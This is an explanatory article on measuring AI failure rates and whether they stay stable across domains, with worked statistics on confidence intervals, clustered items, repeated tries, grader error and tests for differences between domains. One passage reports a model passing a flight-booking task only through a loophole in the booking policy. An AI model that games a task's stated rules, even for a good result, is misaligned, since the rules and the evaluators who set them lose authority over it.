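# Whether AI failure rates are stable across tasks and domains

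## What a failure rate is and what it would mean for it to be stable

The failure rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the number of times it fails divided by the number of times it tries. A chatbot that answers one question in ten wrongly has a failure rate of 10%. Developers, testers and journalists often sum up a system with one such rate. But a test can cover only some of the tasks a system will be given in use, so anyone who relies on the rate elsewhere assumes that it carries over, for example from history questions to legal ones, or from booking flights to repairing software. Whether it does is partly a question of measurement and partly a question of what "carries over" means, because a rate can stay the same in one respect and change in another.

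A dispute about Google's search engine centered on this assumption. Since 2024 Google has prominently displayed AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes, at the top of its results. At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a public test of factual questions that OpenAI built. The overviews were accurate 91% of the time in February 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article. Oumi applied the remaining 9% to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated that the overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate works only if the failure rate on SimpleQA also holds for ordinary Google searches. A Google spokesman said that the test does not reflect what people search for, and Google added that its answer key contains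 errors. Oumi replied that the scores of Google's Gemini models on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers. This addresses the errors in the answer key but does little to answer the other objection, since the corrected version takes its questions from SimpleQA.

The same product had different failure rates depending on what counted as a failure and what was tested. The rate was 9% if only wrong answers count as failures. It was 61% if an overview also fails when its cited pages do not support everything in it, because Oumi found only 39% of overviews both correct and fully supported. In Google's own testing, Gemini 3, the model behind the overviews, gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without the search engine. The same query could also produce a right answer and, seconds later, a wrong one.

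### What goes into a failure rate

An *item* is one question or task in a test, and an *attempt* is one try at an item. These terms follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), except that the guide uses "trial" for an attempt. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. A *domain* is a group of items that share a subject or a kind of work, such as law or customer service. Law can be one domain, or contract law and criminal law can be two. The choice matters because a failure rate that looks steady across broad domains may vary a good deal within them.

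A *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The *scaffold* is the software around it, which gives it tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. A *system* is a model together with its scaffold and settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. Strictly, a failure rate belongs to a system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that evaluating an agent (a system that uses tools over many steps) means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with a single scaffold for each benchmark (a standard set of items), and lists this as a limitation because a different scaffold could have produced different results.

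*Failure* depends on what somebody wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, and the two may intend different things. In a flight-booking task that Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written but got the customer a better result by finding a loophole in the booking policy. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, applies the definition to each attempt, and its mistakes affect the failure rate. Mistakes in the tasks affect it too, because an agent that does the right thing is counted as failing if the answer key is wrong. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Testers must also decide whether a refusal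 to answer counts as a failure or as no attempt at all.

A failure rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of single tries. If the agent must succeed on all three of three tries, its success rate is 0.75³, or about 42%, so its failure rate is about 58%. If one success in three is enough, its failure rate is 0.25³, or under 2%. Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. The strict count is right for a customer who expects the correct refund every time, while the lenient count is enough for a programmer who can check three drafts and discard the bad ones.

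A failure rate depends just as much on which items are tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the larger population of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because another draw from that population would have produced a somewhat different test. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, so testing a model on a thousand history questions may show a lot about how it handles history questions in general but nothing about how it handles tax questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, since that definition limits the claims they can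 make.

A complete statement of a failure rate is therefore rather long, such as "this model, in this scaffold and with these settings, gave a wrong final answer on 10% of single attempts at these 800 questions." Shortening this to "wrong 10% of the time" omits what was measured and under what conditions.

### Odds and log-odds

Most statistical models of failure rates use log-odds instead of percentages. The *odds* of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A failure rate of 10% means one failure for every nine successes, so the odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.111, and the log-odds are ln(0.111) ≈ −2.20.

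A failure rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, lower rates have negative log-odds, and higher rates have positive ones. The scale has no floor or ceiling, so a statistical model can add and subtract on it without producing a failure rate below 0% or above 100%. Doubling the odds of failure always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds. Starting from a failure rate of 10%, doubling the odds gives two failures for every nine successes, a rate of about 18%.

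### Two models with the same overall rate

Suppose two models, A and B, each attempt 200 items in each of four domains, trying each item once, with the same scaffold and grader. The models, domains and numbers are invented.

| Domain | A fails | B fails | A, log-odds | B, log-odds | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 10 (5%) | 18 (9%) | −2.94 | −2.31 | −0.63 |
| Medicine | 14 (7%) | 22 (11%) | −2.59 | −2.09 | −0.50 |
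| Law | 18 (9%) | 21 (10.5%) | −2.31 | −2.14 | −0.17 |
| Tax | 38 (19%) | 19 (9.5%) | −1.45 | −2.25 | +0.80 |
| All 800 items | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |

Both models have a *pooled* rate, the rate over all items together, of 10%. This is a fair description of B in every domain, but it doesn't describe A very well in any of them. A's pooled rate also depends on how many items the tester took from each domain. If the tester took 500 tax items and 100 from each of the other domains, A's pooled rate would be 14.5% and B's 9.75%, even though neither model's rate within any domain had changed.

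Statisticians divide the variation in a table like this into two kinds. A *main effect* is an overall difference between domains or between models. There is a main effect of domain here: for the two models combined, tax is the hardest domain, with 57 failures in 400 attempts, compared with 28 in geography. There is no main effect of model, because the two models have the same total number of failures. If main effects were the only source of variation, A and B would have the same failure rate within each domain: 7% in geography, 9% in medicine, 9.75% in law and 14.25% in tax.

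Main effects alone would predict 28.5 failures from each model in tax, but A has 38 and B has 19. A difference like this, which depends on the pairing of a model with a domain, is called an *interaction*. It also changes how to read the main effect of domain. Tax looks like a hard domain almost entirely because of A's failures, since B fails there about as often as it does in geography.

### Four things "stable" can mean

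The most literal meaning is *same level*, meaning that a model's failure rate is equal in every domain. B comes close, with rates between 9% and 11%, and samples of 200 items would produce differences of that size by chance even if the true rates were identical. A's rates run from 5% to 19%. Plant breeders, who grow the same crop varieties at many sites, call a variety's stability *static* if it performs the same in every environment, a term that *A comparison of statistical methods for assessing winter wheat grain yield stability* takes from Becker and Léon (1988). Static stability suits traits such as disease resistance, which have to stay at the same level everywhere. A firm that can tolerate a fixed number of errors a month similarly needs the failure rate to stay at the same level.

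Breeders also speak of *dynamic* stability, which *Genetic mapping of novel QTL for seed protein stability in food-grade soybean* describes as performance relative to the average of the varieties in each environment. Breeders expect a dry field to yield less than a wet one, so they compare each variety with the others in the same field. For AI models, this comparison can take a weaker or a stronger form.

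The weaker form, *same order*, holds when the model that fails less in one domain fails less in all of them. It doesn't hold for A and B, because A fails less than B in geography, medicine and law but more in tax. It can hold even when failure rates differ enormously between domains, as with three more invented models.

| | Easy domain | Middling domain | Hard domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C fails | 1% | 10% | 50% |
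| D fails | 2.9% | 25% | 75% |
| E fails | 6% | 15% | 55% |
| Log-odds gap, D minus C | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds gap, E minus C | 1.84 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

C's failure rate is fifty times as high in the hard domain as in the easy one, so its level is not stable. But C fails less often than D and E in all three domains. A buyer who only needed to choose between C and D could have tested them in any one of the domains and reached the same decision.

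The stronger form of the comparison is *same gap*, which means that the distance between two models on the log-odds scale is equal in every domain, so there is no interaction on that scale. C and D satisfy it. D's odds of failure are three times C's in each domain, although the difference in percentage points goes from about 2 to 15 to 25. C and E do not satisfy it, even though E is exactly 5 points worse in every domain, because adding 5 points to 1% multiplies the odds of failure by about six, while adding 5 points to 50% changes them little. Whether an interaction exists can therefore depend on the scale, so anyone who claims there is none has to name the scale. The usual reason for preferring log-odds is that the possible differences in percentage points are limited near 0% and 100%. For example, where C fails 1% of the time, no model can be 5 points better.

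Converting rates to log-odds never changes which of two rates is higher, so A's move from ahead of B to behind it in tax is an interaction on either scale. *Stability Indices to Deciphering the Genotype-by-Environment Interaction (GEI) Effect*, a review for plant breeders, calls an interaction *crossover* when the ranking changes between environments and *non-crossover* when only the size of the differences changes. A constant gap (other than zero) guarantees a constant order, but the order can also stay constant while the gap changes, as C and E show.

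A fourth meaning, *predictable variation*, allows the failure rate to differ between domains, provided that we can predict by how much from known features of each domain. Suppose that A's training data stop at some date, and that A fails 5% of items about older facts and 45% of items about facts that changed after that date. Suppose also that the changed facts make up none of the geography items, 5% of the medicine items, 10% of the law items and 35% of the tax items. Those shares give failure rates of 5%, 7%, 9% and 19%, which match A's rates exactly. A's failure rate would then vary between domains but depend in an entirely regular way on the share of items about changed facts, so a tester could forecast a rate of 13% for a fifth domain in which that share is 20%.

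There is reason to doubt the forecast until somebody tests it on the fifth domain. An analyst can usually find a feature that matches four rates after seeing the results, because there are dozens to choose from. But the possibility that the forecast is right still matters, because the overall rate neither confirms it nor rules it out. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often at random.

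### Deciding about one domain from a test in another

Which of these meanings matters depends on the decision. For example, an accountancy firm might want to use A or B for tax questions but have results for them only in geography.

If the firm has already chosen A and wants to know how many tax answers its staff will have to correct, it needs the failure rate to stay at the *same level*. Based on the geography results, it would plan for 10 failures in every 200 answers and get 38. If it only wants to choose between the two models, it needs them to stay in the *same order*. It would choose A based on geography, but A fails twice as often as B in tax. The firm couldn't detect either mistake from the geography results, and collecting more geography items would only make it more confident in its wrong conclusions.

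If the firm also knew that B's rate in tax is 9.5%, perhaps because another firm had published it, it could use *same gap* to forecast A's rate there. A is 0.63 lower than B on the log-odds scale in geography, so the firm would subtract 0.63 from B's log-odds in tax and convert the result back into a rate of about 5%. A's actual rate in tax is 19%. The method fails for A and B because of the interaction, but it would have worked well for C and D, whose rates differ far more between domains than A's do.

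If the firm knew that A's errors came from recent changes in the law, it might still be able to use A despite the 19% failure rate. It could send questions about new rules to a human adviser and leave A the rest, on which we supposed A fails 5% of the time. How large an error is acceptable also depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable where it acts alone. A firm that checks every answer anyway would mostly need more staff time if A failed 19% of the time instead of 5%, whereas a firm that sends the answers directly to clients would give wrong tax advice to almost one in five of them instead of one in twenty.

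## Measuring the failure rate of one model in one domain

Model A failed on 10 of 200 geography items (5%). On another 200 geography items of the same kind, the same model might have failed 7 times, or 14. Comparing that 5% with A's 19% in tax therefore requires knowing how far off each figure could be. A *cell* is the combination of one model and one domain. Its measured failure rate can be off because the test had few items, the items resembled one another, the model did unusually well or badly in that run, or the grader made mistakes.

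### The interval around a rate

The *standard error* measures how far a measured rate typically is from the true one. For a failure rate f on n independent items, it is √(f(1 − f)/n). A's standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, in geography and √(0.19 × 0.81/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points, in tax. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

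A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate, which puts A's geography rate between 2.0% and 8.0%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. The method is unreliable when there are few items or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If A had failed on 1 item in 20, which is also 5%, the interval would start at −4.6%.

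The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error comes from the possible true rate and not from the measured one. With z = 1.96, its two limits are:

(f + z²/(2n) ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For A in geography, the interval is (0.05 + 0.0096 ± 1.96 × 0.0162)/1.0192, or 2.7% to 9.0%. It extends further above 5% than below it because a true rate can't be lower than zero.

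| Result | Measured rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 200 (A, geography) | 5% | 2.0% to 8.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 38 failures in 200 (A, tax) | 19% | 13.6% to 24.4% | 14.2% to 25.0% |
| 1 failure in 20 | 5% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 0 failures in 200 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |

The normal method does worst in the last row. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, as if 200 successes had proved that the model never fails.

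When a test finds no failures, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. After 200 attempts, the bound is 1.5%. (Wilson's 1.9% is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.) Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 300 attempts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

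### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas require independent items. Suppose instead that A's 200 tax items consist of 10 items on each of 20 tax rules. If A gets a rule wrong, it will probably fail several of the items on that rule, so the tenth item adds less information than the first.

The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if items in the same group are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if all the items in a group succeed or fail together. With groups of m items, the variance of the measured rate (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the *design effect*:

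1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 tax items then carry as much information as 200/2.8, or about 71, independent items. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7, and the Wilson interval for A's 19% failure rate widens from 14–25% to about 12–30%.

Measured values of ρ differ widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it for two public tests. GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different details. For one small model, ρ between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. There ρ was only about 0.037 for a typical system, and much of that came from differences in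 difficulty between repositories. But even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. Qiu calculated that 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

When ρ is high, adding items from the same groups barely makes the estimate more precise. In GSM-Symbolic, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would reduce the standard error by only about 2%. A tester who wants a more precise failure rate for tax would gain more from covering more rules than from writing more questions about each one.

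### Two recommendations for error bars

Developers often published test results without intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to add them and recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. Its method estimates what NIST calls generalized accuracy. For grouped questions, it recommends *clustered standard errors*, which use the test results to estimate how alike the items in each group are. For every pair of items in the same group, the calculation multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score. It then sums these products, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If the items in a group tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

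Miller applied this to Anthropic models on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept that normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), work for tests with thousands of items. They object to using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which are increasingly common because expert questions are expensive to write. They simulated test results from known failure rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent items, the normal method's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with smaller samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a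 Bayesian one, which first treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the observed failures and successes.

The disagreement is fairly narrow for independent items. Miller also limits his method to tests with many questions, but one of his invented examples applies it to a programming test with 164, which is within the range Bowyer and colleagues warn about. At 200 items, the choice of method changes A's limits in geography by about one percentage point. There is little reason to avoid the Wilson interval, since it is just as easy to compute and no worse for large samples.

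Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller more sharply about grouped items. In their simulations, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. The comparison somewhat favored this model, because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distributions, the model's intervals generally did no worse than those based on a normal distribution, which is a weaker result.

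Qiu's real test results support the warning about small numbers of groups. He repeatedly drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 10 templates and checked whether 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool. Intervals that ignored the templates contained it only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%. For 40 software tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories gave only 53%, because two repositories provide almost no information about how much repositories differ.

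Qiu's remedy, which is simpler than a Bayesian model, is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same test, and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought the figure to between 93% and 98% on both tests for the concentrated samples. The remedy depends on having suitable data, though, and a value of ρ from other systems may be wrong for a new one, since ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 among 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified.

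### What the average hides

Even a precise failure rate of 10% doesn't show how failures are distributed across items. At one extreme, every item fails one time in ten. At the other, a tenth of the items always fail and the rest never do. If the tester tries each item once, no statistical method can distinguish the two cases, because in both a randomly chosen item has a 10% chance of failing. Trying the items again does distinguish them, because an item that has just failed will fail again 10% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

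If a model's 10% failure rate is spread evenly across requests, a user who sends the same request five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five successes. If instead the same 10% of requests always fail, the chance is 90%. Retrying works well when failures are spread evenly, since two tries both fail only 1% of the time, but it doesn't help when the same requests always fail. A firm can, however, learn which requests those are and give them to a person.

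*τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the customer-service simulation, proposed a measure for this called *pass^k*, the chance that all of k independent tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Programmers already used a more lenient measure, *pass@k*, which requires only one success in k tries.

If item i has failure rate fᵢ, pass^k is the average of (1 − fᵢ)ᵏ over all items. For a given overall failure rate f, it ranges from (1 − f)ᵏ, when every item has the same failure rate, to 1 − f, when some items always fail and the rest never do. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate on single tries has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. That 42% is the lower limit for an agent with this single-try rate, and the upper limit is 75%.

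To estimate pass^k, a tester tries each item n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the item is the share of possible sets of k tries that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 6 successes in 8 tries and k = 3, that is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed success rate, 6/8, gives 42%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

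In real systems, failures are neither spread evenly across tasks nor fully concentrated in certain tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that on τ-bench's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries and passed 25% of tasks on all eight tries. That second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸) if failures were evenly spread and 61% if they were fully concentrated. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3, the share of tasks passed on all three tries, by the success rate on single tries. With a 10% failure rate, this ratio would be 0.81 for evenly spread failures and 1 for fully concentrated ones.

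*AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent, built on the mid-range model GLM-5.1, five times on each of 32 combinations of a scenario and a persona. Fifteen combinations passed formal verification every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The paper calls those 16 a small set, but they are half of the total. The agent's overall quality score still varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because new failures on some tasks were offset by new passes on others.

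Repeated tries also affect the interval, because tries at the same item form a group. Five tries at each of 200 items make 1,000 attempts. If failures are spread evenly, ρ is 0 and the attempts carry the information of 1,000 independent items. If they are fully concentrated, ρ is 1, the design effect is 5, and the information is that of 200 items, exactly what a single try at each would have given. Miller divides the variance of a measured score in the same way:

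variance = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

Here K is the number of tries per item. In his example, items' success rates are spread uniformly from 0% to 100%. Compared with one try per item, two tries reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. So for measuring the failure rate alone, it is usually better to try new items than to retry old ones. But measuring pass^k requires several tries per item.

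### Differences between runs

A model's score can vary between *runs* (passes through a whole test) by much more than independent chance on each item would explain. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a sentence contained a grammar or spelling error, using 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error. Each model took the test three times at its default *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Within a language, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst runs was 22 percentage points. Burkert and colleagues estimate that sampling noise on 100 items would produce a gap of about 10 points.

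Independent chance variation in each answer could hardly explain these differences. Even if a model tossed a coin for every sentence, there would be less than a 1% chance that three runs of 100 sentences would differ by 22 points or more, yet half of the differences here were at least that large. Something must have shifted many answers within a run in the same direction. One possible cause is a change in the service that hosted the model, since Burkert and colleagues used commercial services whose hardware they did not control. Whatever the cause, the Wilson interval for a single run is too narrow when answers within a run are correlated, so the tester needs more runs rather than more sentences in the same run.

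A difference of 22 points is probably larger than most tests would show, because the linguists who wrote the sentences kept only those that at least two of five models had misjudged, and most models scored close to chance. Software tasks gave smaller differences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. Independent chance on each of 500 tasks can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points, so chance alone could explain a figure like 1.5. With that much variation, a claimed improvement of two or three points may be noise, which is why the paper recommends several runs per task.

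Lowering the temperature to 0 removes most of the deliberate randomness, because the model always takes the word with the highest score. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still reverse the choice between two words with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. M-GATE uses temperature 0 for its main grammar results because they are steadier. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model may always get right an item it normally gets right 60% of the time, and always get wrong an item it normally gets right 40% of the time. The runs then agree, but failures are concentrated in fewer items and the overall rate may have changed. In one of Miller's invented examples, this alone raises the success rate from 67% to 75%.

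Burkert and colleagues checked whether temperature affected their results. On the grammar task, accuracy at temperature 0 and at the default setting was equivalent to within five points for four of the five models. The fifth, a DeepSeek model, scored about three points lower at its default setting, and the uncertainty was too large to establish equivalence. The relevant temperature for estimating how often a product fails in use is the one at which the product runs.

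### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a good answer that it marks as a failure, and a *false negative* is a failure that it lets pass. If a is the share of good answers it marks as failures and b is the share of failures it lets pass, the measured failure rate p depends on the true rate f as follows:

p = f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a

Solving for f gives the correction:

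f = (p − a)/(1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for language models that grade answers.

Suppose that A's grader marks 3% of good answers as failures and passes 20% of failures. A's measured failure rate of 5% in geography then implies a true rate of (0.05 − 0.03)/0.77, or 2.6%, and its measured 19% in tax implies (0.19 − 0.03)/0.77, or 20.8%. The measured rate is too high in geography and too low in tax. Good answers are so common in geography that the few marked as failures outnumber the failures that pass. The true rate in tax would be eight times the rate in geography, but the measured rate is less than four times as high, so grader error can make a failure rate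 look more stable across domains than it is.

The correction also widens the interval, because dividing by 0.77 multiplies the standard error by 1.3. Uncertainty about the grader widens it further. Testers estimate a and b by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions, and when failure rates are low, the corrected rate depends heavily on a. If the grader wrongly failed 3 of 100 good answers in such a check, the Wilson interval for a runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. A's corrected failure rate in geography is about 5% at the lower limit and negative at the upper limit.

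A negative result can also mean that the assumed error rates don't apply. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Such a grader would report a failure rate of about 10% for a model that never fails. If it reported 5%, the correction would give −8%, and the tester should suspect either chance or a grader that fails fewer right answers here than it did when it was checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a related problem in comparing models. Applying one estimate of the grader's error rates to two models can bias the comparison if the grader is more accurate on one of them, and the bias grows as 1 − a − b gets smaller. Accuracy can also differ between domains. A language model that grades geography well may know too little about tax to notice A's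 mistakes, so the grader needs a separate check in each domain.

Rechecking only some of a grader's decisions can bias the measured failure rate. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave 150 mathematics problems to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. A program that compared answers by fixed rules put DeepSeek's accuracy 7.89 percentage points below Qwen's. A panel of three language models then rechecked some of the answers that the program had not accepted as correct. When Yang and Hou also counted an answer as correct if the whole panel accepted it, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead. But the panel had rechecked 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures and only 24 of Qwen's 77, so DeepSeek had far more chances to gain points. Yang and Hou acknowledge that the reversal reflects the choice of answers to recheck as well as the change of grader.

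Most of Qwen's other failures were answers that reached the length limit before stating a result. Qwen had 49 of these and DeepSeek had five. When Yang and Hou gave DeepSeek a limit four times as long, it finished all five answers and got three right. They did not repeat Qwen's mathematics test with the longer limit, so it is unclear how many of its 49 unfinished answers were failures of mathematics. A tester can avoid unequal checking by drawing a random sample of the grader's decisions from every cell, including answers it passed, because rechecking only the failures can lower the measured failure rate but not raise it.

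## Testing whether failure rates differ between domains

Models A and B both fail on 10% of items overall, but A's measured rates range from 5% in geography to 19% in tax, while B's stay between 9% and 11%. A tester has to check whether the differences between domains are larger than chance would produce, and then estimate how large the true differences are.

### The test of equal rates

Suppose that A has the same true failure rate in every domain. The best estimate of that rate is the pooled 10%, so A should fail about 20 items in each domain and pass about 180. The *chi-square statistic* measures how far the results are from these expected counts. It is a sum over the failures and successes in every domain:

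χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A's failures differ from 20 by 10, 6, 2 and 18. The squares of these differences add up to 464, and the successes differ from 180 by the same amounts, so χ² = 464/20 + 464/180 ≈ 25.8. B's failures differ from 20 by 2, 2, 1 and 1, so χ² = 10/20 + 10/180 ≈ 0.6.

With four domains, the statistic has 3 *degrees of freedom*, because the total number of failures and the counts for any three domains determine the fourth. If the true rates are equal, the statistic averages 3 and exceeds 7.8 about 5% of the time. The probability of getting a value at least as large as the one observed, if the true rates are equal, is called the *p-value*. It is about 1 in 100,000 for A and 91% for B.

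The test assumes independent items. If the items in every domain came in groups with a design effect of 2.8, as in the earlier example of A's tax items, the tester would have to divide A's statistic by 2.8, leaving 9.2. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 2.7% of the time. This is still evidence of a difference, but far weaker.

Equal rates correspond to the *same level* meaning of stability. *Cochran's Q* provides a similar test for the *same gap* meaning. The log-odds gaps between A and B are −0.63, −0.50, −0.17 and +0.80. The test weights each gap by one over its sampling variance and adds up the weighted squared distances from the weighted average gap. Here Q is about 11.7, again with 3 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.8%. The evidence for an interaction is weaker than the evidence that A's own rates differ, partly because each gap contains the sampling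 error of two models.

### Showing that rates are close

B's high p-value does not show that its rates are equal. Suppose the tester had tried A on only 50 items per domain and found 2, 4, 5 and 9 failures. Those rates (4%, 8%, 10% and 18%) are close to A's earlier rates, but χ² is now 5.8 and the p-value is 12%. The tester would find no significant difference, even though A's failure rate really does vary almost fourfold. Treating a lack of significance as stability would therefore make models look more stable when they are tested on fewer items.

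An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on whoever claims stability. The tester chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and tries to rule out a larger true difference in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, and gives the same result as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

B's largest difference is between medicine (11%) and geography (9%). The standard error of this 2-point difference is 3.0 points, so the 90% interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 3.0, or −2.9 to 6.9 points. B therefore fails the equivalence test at a margin of 5 points, even though its measured rates look almost identical. With the same rates and about 550 items per domain, it would pass. The tester can claim that all four domains are equivalent only if all six pairs pass, and because of this requirement, the six comparisons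 need no further correction.

The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because every set of results passes at some margin. B passes at 7 points, and even A passes at 20. The margin should depend on the decision, for example on how many extra wrong answers a firm's staff could correct. Burkert and colleagues used a 5-point margin to compare temperature settings. But if a model fails 1% of the time in one domain, that margin would allow it to fail six times as often in another. A margin on the log-odds scale may be more sensible when failures are rare.

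Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose a rule without a margin in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The rule compares Bayesian *highest posterior density intervals*, the narrowest ranges that contain a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%, given the data. It treats two models as performing differently if their intervals do not overlap, and equivalently if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A partial overlap is inconclusive. Luettgau and colleagues consider it an advantage that the rule can support equivalence, whereas ordinary significance tests are inconclusive whenever they find no difference.

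The equivalence part of this rule has a serious flaw: it is easier to satisfy with less data. Suppose a model fails 200 of 2,000 items in one domain, with an interval of about 9% to 11%, and 3 of 20 items in another, with an interval of roughly 5% to 35%. The first interval lies inside the second, so the two rates would count as equivalent, even though the second could be three times the first. The rule for differences is too strict. If two intervals are equally wide, the gap between the estimates must be about 1.4 times as large for the intervals to separate as for an ordinary test to find a difference. It would be better to compute an interval for the difference itself and compare it with a margin, which the same Bayesian models allow.

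### Looking for the worst domain

Checking many domains separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 domains, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each domain would need a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real differences harder to detect.

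The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the differences that the tester reports. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times 5%/m. The tester then reports the differences that correspond to that p-value and all those before it.

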